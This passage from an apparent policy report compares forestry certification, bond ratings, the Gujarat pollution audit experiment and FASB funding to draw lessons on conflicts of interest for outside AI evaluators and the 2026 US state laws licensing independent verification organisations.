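SFI began in 1995 as a voluntary code of conduct for members of the American Forest & Paper Association, the industry's national trade body, according to *The Sustainable Forestry Initiative Program*. Critics soon attacked it for lacking independent certification, BuildingGreen reported in *AF&PA Loses Members Over Sustainable Forestry* (1996). In *Sustainable Forest Industry*, a later letter to BuildingGreen, a defender of SFI replied that the programme was still evolving and aimed to become the recognised American standard.

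A separate corporation, the Sustainable Forestry Board, took over the Sustainable Forestry Initiative (SFI) standard. In 2006 it announced that SFI would become "fully independent" the following January, according to SFI's own report. Kathy Abusow, SFI's head, later told Packaging Impressions that SFI's board represented environmental, social and industry interests equally.

Equal numbers of seats do not by themselves give each group a veto, even though this arrangement looks much like FSC's on paper. If the board decides by simple majority, industry directors and those from one other group could outvote the third. Who chooses the environmental directors also matters a lot, because an industry that could choose them would probably pick mild critics.

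### How strict the two standards are

Researchers have disagreed about whether competition between the labels made them stricter or weaker. Judge-Lord and colleagues argue that these researchers disagreed partly because they were measuring different things. A standard's scope is the set of issues it mentions. Its prescriptiveness is how far it requires specific actions, and its performance level is how demanding those actions are. A standard that tells landowners to "consider" streams has the same scope as one that bans logging within a fixed distance of them, but is much less prescriptive.

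Judge-Lord and colleagues compared the two American standards on 48 issues, which they took from a US Green Building Council report, between 2008 and 2016. The two had similar scope throughout. SFI often used language like FSC's but left out the costly compulsory thresholds. Their comparison includes these examples:

| Issue | FSC's American standard | SFI |
|---|---|---|
| Indigenous peoples' rights | Free, prior and informed consent, on public and private land | A written policy that commits to respecting rights |
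| Endangered species | Survey for vulnerable species or assume they are present | A programme to protect them at known sites |
| Turning forest into other land | Banned, with narrow exceptions | No specific policy |
| Public reporting | On public and private land | On public land |

Both standards became more prescriptive over the period, but FSC's changed more, a pattern the researchers call "upwardly divergent". FSC's new requirements were also more likely to cost companies money, while many of SFI's may have benefited them. Competition with the more lenient SFI therefore did not weaken FSC's written rules, nor did it raise SFI's to the same level. It is less clear how much the labels were responding to each other. For example, both began to cover carbon emissions in 2010, but one may have copied the other or both may have reacted to the same outside pressure.

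The comparison began a year after SFI became independent of the trade association, so the gap widened even under a board that was supposed to be balanced. This suggests that changing a board's composition may not remove the influence of a body's founders, particularly if the same companies remain its main customers, but two labels are too few to establish that. The study also covers only written rules, and a landowner could ignore a strict rule if the auditor didn't check it.

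### The auditors and the critics

Under both labels, the company being audited pays the auditor. FSC's certifiers compete for clients, so a landowner who wants FSC's mark can still shop for a lenient auditor. The chambers vote on the rules but do not judge whether a particular auditor was thorough enough. Most of the evidence that this kind of payment changes audit results comes from other fields, such as pollution auditing.

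FSC addresses this through accreditation, and describes itself as the only forest label with an integrated programme for systematically checking its certifiers. This should help, since a lax certifier damages the whole label. But FSC also wants its label to spread, and excluding a large certifier could mean losing many certified forests. An accreditor with no interest in the label's growth would find it easier to exclude one.

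Greenpeace International, one of FSC's founding members, let its membership lapse in 2018. Its later critical review of certification schemes, *Destruction Certified*, covers FSC and quotes a Unilever executive's warning that certification does not mean deforestation-free. In 2021, Earthsight published an open letter calling on FSC to reform urgently, signed by multiple organisations.

FSC generally defends its governance by saying that equal chambers prevent any single interest from dominating. That is a good reply to the claim that companies write the rules alone, but it does not answer Earthsight's complaint, because the system is designed to let the economic chamber veto proposals. The formal balance also does not show which environmental groups remain. If the toughest critics leave, the environmental chamber keeps its third of the vote, and the more accommodating members who stay have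 a larger share of it.

### What a sponsor reveals about a label

Shoppers rarely know any of this, but they may know who is behind a label. In *The institutional design of ecolabels*, Darnall, Ji and Potoski (2017) examined whether that is a useful guide. They combined complete records for 87 environmental labels from an online directory with a survey of the managers of another 102, who each reported whether their label had certain rules.

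| Rule | Industry sponsors (41 labels) | Government sponsors (31) | Independent sponsors (117) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies must supply specific data | 93% | 90% | 79% |
| Sponsor assesses environmental or social impact | 46% | 71% | 70% |
| Performance must improve over time | 44% | 61% | 62% |
| Outside auditor required | 49% | 68% | 64% |
| Outside certification required | 54% | 55% | 68% |
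| Corrective action reports required | 68% | 65% | 80% |
| Assessments or audits made public | 24% | 36% | 38% |

Independent labels, including those of environmental NGOs, did better than industry labels on six of the seven rules, and four of those differences were statistically significant at the 5% level. The differences between independent and government labels were weaker. Industry labels were under-represented in the sample, perhaps because managers with weak rules were less willing to answer. If so, the true gap between independent and industry labels is wider.

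Even so, the sponsor is only a rough guide, since 36% of independent labels did not require an outside auditor and 49% of industry labels did. The answers also came from the labels' own managers and recorded whether a rule existed, which is little evidence of how demanding it was. Darnall, Ji and Potoski add that some independent sponsors may depend on industry money, which their categories would not reveal.

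### Whom shoppers trust

*Third-Party Certification, Sponsorship and Consumers' Ecolabel Use* (Darnall, Ji and Vázquez-Brust, 2016) analysed an online survey of 1,278 British consumers. Respondents rated how much they trusted government, environmental NGOs and private companies to give credible information about climate change. They also looked at five labels and said how likely each was to influence their choices in a shop.

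People who trusted government more had 31% higher odds of saying that such labels affected what they bought, equivalent to a chance of about 57% instead of 50%. Greater trust in NGOs went with 18% higher odds. For the FSC label and two European Union labels, the odds were 20% to 58% higher, depending on the label and the type of trust. One of the EU labels had no outside certification, yet trust was linked to its use in much the same way.

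The less people trusted business, the more likely they were to use the EU and FSC labels and the Soil Association's organic label. The researchers classed the Soil Association's label as business-sponsored, but it has outside certification. People who distrusted business were no more likely to use the Mobius loop, a recycling symbol the researchers classed as business-sponsored and uncertified. The researchers concluded that outside certification may help a distrusted sponsor win people over.

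That conclusion depends on comparing one organic food label with one recycling symbol. Shoppers may buy organic food because they think it is healthier, which is not a reason to choose recycled packaging. The researchers acknowledge this but think it is unlikely to explain the results, since the two EU labels also differ in how much they benefit the buyer. The survey also measured only what people said they would do, and it cannot show that trust caused the difference.

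*Signaling the Green Sell* (Atkinson and Rosenthal, 2014) reports an experiment with 233 people that varied whether a label came from a government or a company and whether its claim was specific or general. Participants trusted specific claims more. The source mattered only for products people buy without much thought. For those products, the company's label produced more favourable attitudes, so distrust of business in general does not always carry over to a particular label.

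### How doctors read a disclosure

Doctors are more like the readers of an AI evaluation than shoppers are, because they are trained to judge a study's methods. *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues, 2012) asked 269 American specialists in internal medicine to read three summaries each, describing trials of three invented drugs. The trials varied in rigour (high, medium or low) and in stated funding. Some summaries mentioned no funder, some named the National Institutes of Health (NIH), a government agency, and others named a large drug company.

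The doctors recognised good methods. Compared with a medium-rigour trial, a low-rigour trial lowered their odds of being willing to prescribe a drug by 36%, and a high-rigour trial roughly tripled them. But naming a drug company as the funder cut the odds by 32% compared with naming no funder, and by about half compared with naming the NIH. Kesselheim told Medical Xpress (2012) that doctors marked down industry studies by a similar amount whether their quality was high or low.

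If the effects of rigour and funding simply multiply, the doctors' odds of prescribing compare like this, with a medium-rigour NIH trial set at 1:

| Rigour of the trial | NIH funding | Drug company funding |
|---|---|---|
| High | 3.1 | 1.6 |
| Medium | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Low | 0.6 | 0.3 |

Doctors still found a rigorous company trial more persuasive than a low-quality NIH trial. They found a medium-quality company trial slightly less persuasive than the low-quality NIH trial, but that difference is small enough to be chance.

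Discounting company-funded trials may have been sensible. The Incidental Economist's *How physicians use financial conflicts of interest disclosures* points out that a summary cannot show whether a company withheld data, left unfavourable trials unpublished or hired a ghostwriter. If companies do these things more often than public funders, a careful reader should discount even their well-designed trials. But it is unclear by how much, and applying the same discount to every company is unfair to those that hid nothing.

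*Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (NEJM, 2012) notes that the doctors also knew the trials were invented and the study was about disclosure. Researchers hid the purpose of two later experiments, and neither showed a clear effect.

Buffel du Vaure, Boutron and colleagues (2014), in *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, showed 354 French general practitioners one summary each of a real company-funded trial. A third saw no disclosure, a third saw who funded the trial, and the rest saw both the funder and the trial researchers' conflicts of interest. Compared with no disclosure, confidence on a scale from 0 to 10 was 0.2 points higher when only the funder was disclosed and 0.4 points lower when both were. Both differences could easily be due to chance. Buffel du Vaure's team designed the study to detect only a large effect, and the results don't rule out a drop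 of more than one point when both were disclosed.

In the Netherlands, Tijdink, Smulders and colleagues (2019), in *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, sent psychiatrists a summary of an invented trial, and 395 completed the survey. Those who saw a company named as funder rated the trial's credibility 4.64 out of 10 on average, compared with 4.76 among the others. Yet when asked afterwards, the same psychiatrists strongly agreed that a drug company can influence a trial's results. They apparently did not apply this belief to the trial they had just rated. Those who had recently met a company's sales representative rated the trial's credibility 0.63 points higher, though the study cannot show that the meeting caused this.

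The most likely explanation for the conflicting results is that the doctors paid different amounts of attention to funding. The doctors in Kesselheim's study knew what it was about and could compare three summaries with different funders, whereas the French and Dutch doctors read one summary each and had no particular reason to think about funding. A disclosure at the bottom of a page may have little effect unless something prompts the reader to use it.

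### Two mistakes about trust

A reader who judges an evaluation by its sponsor can dismiss sound work, as Kesselheim's doctors may have done with the rigorous company trials, or accept weak work because they trust the sponsor. In the British survey, people who trusted government seemed not to care whether its label had outside certification. If people treat NGO labels the same way, they may trust the 32% of independent labels that do not require such certification more than the labels' rules justify.

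A weak evaluator might therefore win trust just by replacing its industry directors with respected academics. If a sound evaluator takes company money, it would probably gain more trust by publishing its evidence than by issuing another statement about its values.

These findings apply only partly to expert users of AI evaluations, such as engineers, insurers and corporate buyers. The British survey applies least, because a person choosing toilet paper has a few seconds and little at stake, while a bank choosing an AI model can hire someone to read the report. The experiments with doctors suggest that experts do take a sponsor into account when they notice one, but that they may not notice.

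AI experts may rely on the sponsor more than doctors do. Kesselheim's doctors could check the summary for well-known signs of a good trial, such as random assignment and a large sample. Readers of METR's redacted November report had fewer such signs, so METR's reputation mattered more. But AI is a small field, and many experts know the evaluators personally, so they may have formed an opinion before they reach the disclosure.

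A direct test would be fairly cheap. Researchers could give engineers and corporate buyers versions of one evaluation report that differ in their AEF-1 disclosures and in the quality of their methods, and keep the purpose hidden until the end. The sample would have to be larger than the French one. Reliably detecting an effect of a fifth of a standard deviation, which is small but could still matter to a company's sales, would take about 500 readers per version. There may not be enough specialists in AI evaluation for this, but there are plenty of professional buyers of AI systems.

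## Bond ratings, pollution audits and accounting standards: changing who pays

Doctors may trust a trial less when they learn that a drug company paid for it, but their reaction cannot show whether the money changed the trial. To find out whether funding has such an effect, researchers need a case in which the payer changed while the thing being judged stayed much the same. American bond ratings in the 1970s and pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat come close. American accounting standards also got a new payer in 2002, though the effects are harder to measure.

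### Bond ratings before and after 1974

A bond rating grades how likely a borrower is to repay its debt, with AAA as the highest grade. In 1970 the rating agency Moody's began charging issuers, the borrowers whose bonds it rated. Its rival Standard & Poor's (S&P) charged investors until July 1974, then switched to charging issuers too. For about four years, issuers paid Moody's and investors paid S&P, often for ratings of the same bond.

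Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, made use of this overlap. They took corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978 and compared each bond's S&P rating with its Moody's rating. The effect of the switch is then

(S&P − Moody's, after July 1974) − (S&P − Moody's, before July 1974).

Comparing S&P's ratings only with its own earlier ones could miss a rise relative to Moody's. Suppose each rating category is worth one point, and a recession lowers Moody's average from 7.0 to 6.7, while S&P's falls only from 6.8 to 6.7. S&P's average has fallen, but it has risen by 0.2 points relative to Moody's.

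S&P rated bonds lower than Moody's did while investors paid S&P, but the difference disappeared once issuers paid instead. In their summary of the paper (2011), Jiang and colleagues put the average rise in S&P's ratings at about a fifth of a rating category, equivalent to one bond in five moving up a full category. This cut the interest rate by roughly a tenth of a percentage point and saved an issuer about $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds with the greatest conflict of interest, meaning those that probably brought in higher fees or had weaker credit. A general change in S&P's methods would probably have affected other bonds too.

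However, Moody's was paid by issuers throughout, so S&P's ratings were moving towards those of an agency that already had the same conflict. The comparison cannot show whether S&P became too generous or had been too harsh before. Bonsall (2014), in *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties*, argues that issuers who hire an agency also share private information with it. Bonsall found that issuer-paid agencies became more accurate and timely in predicting default, relative to investor-paid ones, and that their more optimistic ratings predicted higher profits.

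Ratings are supposed to predict default, so Bonsall's study comes closer to testing accuracy. Both findings could be right, since an agency that learns more from its clients may predict default better overall and still rate them generously in close cases. The pattern among weaker borrowers doesn't settle the question, because they may also have more private information to share. The 1974 switch is therefore good evidence that who pays affects ratings, but much weaker evidence that it makes them wrong.

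The law also changed soon after S&P's switch. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, began using ratings to decide how much capital brokers had to hold against their bonds, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Credit Rating Agencies* (2024). The change applied to both agencies, so comparing the two removes its effect unless it influenced S&P more.

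### Other payers and owners

Rules like the SEC's can give investors a reason to want generous ratings too. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) found that Egan-Jones, which investors pay, tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. A better rating can let an investor collect the high yield without setting aside the capital a risky bond would normally require.

Agencies with the same payment model can also differ a good deal. Qin and Zhou (2025), in *Are investor-paid credit ratings superior?*, found that S&P, which issuers pay, was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch, which issuers also pay, was less strict and no more accurate. An agency's skill and reputation presumably matter too.

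A rating agency's ownership can also affect its ratings. Two investment firms, Berkshire Hathaway and Davis Selected Advisors, together held about 23.5% of Moody's from 2001 to 2010. *Does it matter who owns Moody's?* (Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou, 2015) found that Moody's gave higher ratings than S&P to companies in which these two shareholders had important stakes. The difference was greater when the stake was larger or had been held longer, and better information at Moody's did not explain it. Andreessen Horowitz has stakes in both Arena and several model developers, and the study is a reason to check whether those stakes affect Arena's ratings.

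### Why issuers still pay

Before the 2008 financial crisis, the big rating agencies gave AAA ratings to many mortgage-backed securities that they later downgraded, often to below investment grade. By early 2007, rating such complex products brought in 53% of Moody's revenue, according to figures cited by the Congressional Research Service. A study summarised by the Review of Finance found that agencies were most optimistic about whichever kind of bond earned them the most at the time.

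In 2010 Congress responded with the Dodd-Frank Act, which required more disclosure and required at least half of each agency's directors to be independent. The act also directed the SEC to study a system for assigning agencies to these complex products, so that issuers could not choose their own. The U.S. Code's *Study and rulemaking on assigned credit ratings* still requires the SEC to set one up, but only as it "determines is necessary or appropriate". A 2012 SEC staff study found that assignment might reduce the conflict, but also that an issuer could accept the assigned agency's rating and then buy a second, more favorable one to present with it. The SEC did not go ahead with the system after the study.

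Credit rating agencies still mainly use the issuer-pays model, according to an SEC staff report (2025). The three largest agencies had issued 94% of the ratings outstanding at the end of 2023, down from almost 99% in 2007. The SEC manages the conflict of interest through rules rather than by changing who pays. Staff who sell an agency's services may not help decide ratings, and an agency may not rate an issuer that supplied 10% or more of its revenue in the previous year, unless the SEC grants an exemption.

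Another rule addresses the problem of job offers. In certain cases when an analyst leaves, the agency must check whether a conflict influenced the analyst's ratings and promptly correct or confirm any that were affected. METR could do the same when an evaluator leaves to join a developer. Unlike a cooling-off period, this review doesn't require the departing person's cooperation.

Such rules still depend on someone checking compliance. After SEC staff complained that one agency wasn't monitoring certain kinds of investment account, the agency reviewed old statements and found that an analyst had sat on several rating committees while owning the issuer's securities.

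### The Gujarat experiment

The Gujarat experiment went much further, because it changed who chose the auditor as well as who paid. Under the existing scheme, which the state's High Court set up in 1996, highly polluting plants had to hire a certified auditor, who measured their pollution three times a year and reported to the plant and the state regulator. The scheme had safeguards on paper: auditors had to renew their certification every two years, an audit firm could serve the same plant for only three years in a row, and an auditor could lose the right to work for filing a false report.

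These safeguards evidently failed. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but an honest audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost about 40,000 rupees. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) infers that auditors often reported measurements they had not taken.

Working with the regulator, Duflo and colleagues studied all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat during 2009 and 2010. They left 240 plants under the old system and randomly chose the other 233 for a new one with four parts:

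- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the auditors' readings, typically within two weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

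Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of plants under the old system, whose auditors had no warning that this might happen. Those auditors had reported 7% of plants over the legal limit for particles in smoke, but the colleges found 59% over it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where a plant would appear to comply without seeming suspiciously clean.

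The results across all pollutants, worked out from the researchers' estimates, were:

| System | Readings within the limit, according to the colleges | Readings within the limit, according to the auditors | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant hires and pays its auditor | 55.7% | 84.5% | 28.8 points |
| Reformed system | 61.5% | 66.9% | 5.4 points |

The reform cut false "compliant" readings by about 80%, but auditors under the new system still reported suspiciously many particle readings just below the limit.

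Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 active in the second year. The same firm was about 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a plant in the reformed system than at one that had hired it. Better auditors joining the new system therefore cannot explain the result. Since the firms also had the same training in both systems, the result suggests that an evaluator's good character is a poor substitute for good incentives.

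About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the reformed plants. Much of this difference came from a few extremely dirty plants under the old system. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the difference was between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the share of readings within the limits barely rose.

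The worst polluters were the ones that cleaned up, probably because they had the most to fear from an honest audit. When a plant's readings were more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened it with closure or cut off its power in over 70% of its actions. When readings were above the limit but by no more than half, it did so in fewer than 10%.

### Four changes at once

Every plant in the reformed group received all four parts of the reform, so the experiment cannot show how much each part contributed. Testing every combination of the four parts would need 16 groups, and dividing the 473 plants among them would leave about 30 in each, too few to detect most effects.

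Auditors in the new system reported higher pollution from the first season, before the accuracy bonus existed, so the first three parts seem to have had some effect without it. When the bonus began in the second year, reported pollution rose by another 0.26 standard deviations compared with the old system. But every auditor in the new system got the bonus at the same time, so this estimate depends on assumptions about how reported pollution would otherwise have changed.

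Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the package depend on each other. A central fund does little if plants can still choose a lenient auditor, and without re-checks, auditors might simply keep the higher pay or pass it back to their clients. With re-checks alone, plants would still decide whom to hire, so auditors would still have a reason to build a reputation for leniency. This reasoning is convincing but is not an experimental result. Advocates of pooled funding for evaluators can therefore cite Gujarat as evidence for the package, but not for a pool on its own.

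The researchers financed the central fund with money they had raised for the study, not by charging the plants, so the experiment did not test whether plants that had to pay into such a fund would find other ways to influence it. The experiment also lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the re-checkers might eventually have begun colluding with the auditors.

### A compulsory fee for accounting standards

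The third case, the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), is a standards body rather than an evaluator. It is a private organisation that writes the rules American companies follow when they report their profits and debts. It used to rely on publication sales and voluntary contributions, many from companies that had to follow its rules and from the accounting firms that audited them.

The danger of this arrangement was clear in 2001, when the trustees of FASB's new international counterpart, the International Accounting Standards Board, were asking companies for money. Arthur Andersen, the auditor of the energy company Enron, wrote in an email that Enron's chief accounting officer wanted to know whether a donation would bring access to the people involved in making the rules. The proposed donation was reportedly $500,000 over five years. Enron went bankrupt that December, and the email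 became public during the Senate's investigations the next year. It is evidence that Enron hoped to buy access, but it doesn't show that any standard was changed.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 replaced FASB's voluntary contributions with an annual fee on listed companies that rises with their market value. A company that dislikes a new standard can no longer withhold its money in response. The act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit that decides who may audit listed companies, inspects samples of their audits and fines auditors who break the rules. A similar fee pays for most of the PCAOB's work.

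Sarbanes-Oxley did not change who hires the auditors. Duflo and colleagues note that three former SEC chairmen spoke in favour of requiring companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress did not adopt the idea. American company audits and bond ratings both lack most of the reforms tested in Gujarat.

| Part of the Gujarat reform | US company audits | US bond ratings |
|---|---|---|
| A third party assigns the judge | No | No, although Congress proposed it for complex products |
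| A central fund pays the judge | No | No |
| Someone independent re-checks the work | The PCAOB inspects a sample of audits | The SEC examines agencies' procedures each year |
| Pay depends on measured accuracy | No | No |

A dispute over share options allows a rough comparison of FASB before and after the fee. In 1993 it proposed that companies count the options they gave employees as a cost, which would have reduced reported profits. Companies objected fiercely, the Senate voted 88 to 9 for a resolution against the plan, and FASB settled for disclosure in a footnote. In 2004, with the fee in place, it tried again. The House of Representatives voted 312 to 111 to block most of the rule, but FASB issued it anyway. Secure funding may have helped it resist the pressure, but so may the accounting scandals of the intervening years, which had made companies' objections less persuasive.

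FASB was less firm in 2009. That March, members of a House subcommittee told FASB's chairman to relax the rules on how banks valued assets that nobody was buying, and threatened to legislate if it did not. FASB relaxed the rules three weeks later. The fee did not protect FASB from this pressure, because it exists under a law that Congress can change. The SEC also reviews the amount every year.

The PCAOB is more exposed to political pressure, since the SEC appoints its members and approves its budget. The SEC removed the PCAOB's chairman in 2021, a few months after a new president took office, and in 2025, after another change of president, the next chair resigned at the SEC's request. The House passed a budget bill in 2025 that would have abolished the PCAOB and moved its work to the SEC. The Senate's parliamentarian ruled that the provision did not belong in that kind of bill, and the PCAOB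 survived. FASB faced less disruption that year and continued to set standards, funded by the fee.

A levy also doesn't settle who sits on the board. Abigail Allen and Karthik Ramanna's *Towards an Understanding of the Role of Standard Setters in Standard Setting* (2013) compared FASB members' backgrounds with the standards they proposed. Members who had worked in financial services were more likely to propose standards that made accounts more relevant to investors but less reliable, partly because they favoured recording assets at estimated current values. People who have spent a career in finance may sincerely prefer market values, so this does not show that the members were helping former employers. But funding FASB differently would not have changed those preferences.

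### What each remedy would need in AI

Random assignment needs a list of evaluators who can all do the job. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment. Of the few dozen AI evaluators, perhaps only two or three could cover a speciality such as biological risk, few enough for a developer to stay on good terms with all of them. Assignments would also have to last several years, because an evaluator needs time to learn how a developer works. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer terms in financial auditing for the same reason. The developer would also have to label any extra evaluation it bought itself. Otherwise it could advertise the more favourable result, as the SEC's staff feared.

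A re-check works only if the thing being measured stays the same and there is an agreed way to measure it. The colleges in Gujarat measured the same pollutants at the same outlets with the same equipment. For AI, a developer would have to keep the exact version of the model available and give the second evaluator the same access as the first. Even then, two honest evaluators could disagree because they wrote different prompts or spent different amounts of time looking for a flaw.

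The small number of developers makes this harder. If six companies each released four major models a year, re-checking a fifth of the evaluations would mean about five re-checks. Duflo and colleagues had 1,118 pairs of readings from one season. With only five re-checks, nobody could tell a lenient evaluator from an unlucky one, so it would make sense to re-check nearly every important evaluation.

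Paying AI evaluators for accuracy looks premature. In Gujarat the colleges' readings were close to the truth, but a second AI evaluator's results may not be. If an evaluator's bonus depended on agreeing with a second evaluator, both would have a reason to run the usual tests and report the usual results. An evaluator who found a danger the other had missed would lose money. A bonus would be safer for narrow questions with checkable answers, such as whether a known attack still works.

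The SEC's limit on income from one client would not work for AI evaluation because there are too few leading developers. An evaluator with six equally large clients gets about 17% of its income from each, and it would need at least 11 to keep each below 10%. Evaluators of the leading developers would have to earn most of their money elsewhere or draw it from a common fund.

A levy is probably the easiest of these remedies to copy, because it does not depend on settled tests. It needs a law that says who must pay, and a budget fixed for several years so that politicians cannot punish an unwelcome finding at the next annual review. Thousands of companies pay FASB's fee, but a handful would pay most of a levy on frontier AI. None of them could refuse to pay, but each would have a strong incentive to lobby over how the body spent the money.

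Gujarat's reform also relied on powers that AI evaluators mostly lack. A plant that failed to submit an audit could lose its water and electricity, so turning the auditor away was risky. The dirtiest plants cut their pollution because an honest report could lead the regulator to shut them down. An AI developer would have much less reason to act on an honest report if no authority could delay its next release.

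## Licensed AI verifiers: public oversight and pooled funding

In 2026 three American states passed laws that bring outside AI evaluators under some public control. Most of this legislation concerns independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that a government licenses or designates to check AI systems or companies against set criteria. A government can revoke a lenient evaluator's licence, a sanction that is not available under a voluntary standard like AEF-1. None of these laws stops AI developers from paying their own evaluators, so advocates have separately proposed pooled funds to act as intermediaries between them.

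### How licensed verification would work

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes the model in most detail. Lawmakers decide which risks and uses of AI need an outside check. A licensor decides which organisations are competent and independent enough to carry it out. The independent verification organisation (IVO) then writes a plan naming the version of the system, the questions it will try to answer and the evidence it needs. It runs its tests and reports the findings, and regulators, courts, insurers and buyers decide how to act on them.

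A finding would apply only to the version and use that the IVO examined. If an IVO checked a model as a tool for drafting emails, an employer could not cite the result when using the same model to screen job applicants. An IVO that lacked the material it needed could report that the evidence was insufficient, so a developer could not pass by withholding information.

Kalkar and colleagues want IVOs to examine the AI tools that schools and ordinary businesses use, as well as the most advanced models. Chowdhury runs Humane Intelligence, a start-up that helps companies evaluate such tools, so the wider scope could bring it customers. The proposal is still probably sound, since a hiring tool can produce unfair decisions about thousands of people without causing what a legislature would call a catastrophe.

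### What the American laws require

The state laws share much with Hadfield and Clark's regulatory markets but give the government a smaller role. Illinois, for example, does not license its auditors.

| Law or bill | Status | Who licenses or registers verifiers | Must developers use one? | Who chooses and pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Signed 9 September 2026; criteria due by January 2028 | Government Operations Agency | No | The developer may do both |
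| California AB 1405 | Signed 9 September 2026; registration compulsory from January 2029 | Government Operations Agency | No, but only registered auditors may audit compliance with state AI rules | The company under audit may do both |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed 6 July 2026; audits from January 2028 | Nobody | Yes, every year, for large frontier developers | The developer |
| Connecticut pilot | Enacted 27 May 2026; July 2027 to June 2030 | Department of Consumer Protection, for up to five IVOs | No | The developer chooses; no stated rule on payment |
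| Federal FRONTIER AI Act | Introduced July 2026 | Department of Commerce | Yes, every six months, for very large frontier developers | No rule in published summaries |

Sources disagree about which Connecticut bill contains the pilot. OLR's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026), an analysis by the legislature's research office, places it in Senate Bill 5. Hunton's *Connecticut Signs Comprehensive AI Bill into Law* (2026) reports that this bill became law on 27 May. Kalkar and colleagues place the pilot in House Bill 5222, which FastDemocracy's *HB 5222* (2026) lists as a separate act on consumer protection. The research office wrote its analysis in April, before the final vote, so some details may have changed.

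California's main IVO law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), lets an IVO accept payment "at reasonable market rates" from the company it assesses, provided that the payment does not depend on the result. Illinois has a similar rule. Such a rule prohibits paying an IVO more for a pass but otherwise leaves the company-pays model unchanged.

Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) point out in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that Illinois went further than California and New York by making an annual audit compulsory. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version engrossed before final passage, the auditor checks whether a developer has complied with the act's transparency rules and with its own published safety framework. The auditor may recommend better procedures for complying, but the act does not require the auditor to judge whether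 the framework is good enough, so a developer that promised little could easily comply with its own framework.

California therefore has a designation system that developers don't have to use, while Illinois requires audits but has no system for designating auditors. A developer could combine the two by hiring a California IVO for its Illinois audit. However, California's deadline for its criteria is the day Illinois's audits become compulsory, so the first auditors in Illinois may well have no designation.

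Two other proposals are less advanced. An Ohio bill would create a voluntary licence under the state's attorney general. A federal discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would have federal licensees audit frontier models twice a year and would override some state AI laws. It would also protect IVOs from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct, leaving people harmed by an IVO's carelessness with little legal recourse against it.

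### Applying the independence rules to real ties

California's second law has the most detailed independence rules. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), it bars auditors from audits where they have any financial, business, employment or other tie that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence, and it adds several specific bans. Illinois bans financial interests between the developer and the auditor, and otherwise relies on disclosure of conflicts among the auditor's staff. The two laws would treat the ties discussed in earlier sections quite differently.

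| Tie | California AB 1405 | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|
| A team member negotiates for a job at the developer during the audit | Forbidden | Disclose |
| A team member left a relevant job at the developer six months ago | Forbidden | Disclose |
| A team member joins the developer a month after the audit | Allowed, unless talks began during the audit | Allowed |
| The developer owns shares in the auditor | Forbidden if likely to impair independence | Forbidden |
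| A rival developer owns shares in the auditor | Forbidden if likely to impair independence | No specific rule |
| The auditor reviews a safeguard that it built for the developer | Forbidden | No specific rule |

If METR's study of Anthropic had been an audit under the California law, the evaluator who was discussing a job at the company would have had to end the talks or leave the study. The former OpenAI employee who contributed to METR's *Frontier Risk Report* might also have had to step aside, depending on when they left and what their job was. These restrictions improve on AEF-1's checklist.

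An earlier draft of the California bill also barred auditors from taking a job with a company within 12 months of auditing it. The legislature dropped that clause, although it was the one that dealt most directly with the hope of a future job. Without it, the brother in Bak-Coleman's parable could sign a favourable report and start job talks with his sister's company a few days later.

The law also exempts licensed accountants from its independence rules if they follow their profession's own. Accountants have had much longer to develop such rules, so the exemption does not necessarily weaken audits. But two firms auditing the same model could face different restrictions on which staff they can assign.

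Illinois's rule on share ownership has the same gap as AEF-1, because it covers only the two parties to the audit contract. While Anthropic owned part of Goodfire, OpenAI's embedded assessor, Anthropic could not hire Goodfire for its own Illinois audit, but OpenAI still could.

The public may see little of the evidence under either law. In California, the auditor gives its report to the company, and AB 1405 does not require anyone to publish it. In Illinois, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days. Under the engrossed text, even state officials who ask for the report get it with the permitted redactions. Brundage and colleagues proposed letting regulators read the full report in some cases.

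### Losing a licence

California's Government Operations Agency must write procedures for suspending or ending an IVO's designation. These must cover failure to follow appropriate standards, false statements, conflicts that impair independence, poor records, cybersecurity lapses, and conduct that casts doubt on the IVO's integrity or competence. The agency can remove a registered auditor for any violation of AB 1405, but must first give the auditor a chance to fix the problem or contest the decision. Illinois has no comparable procedure because it does not issue licences.

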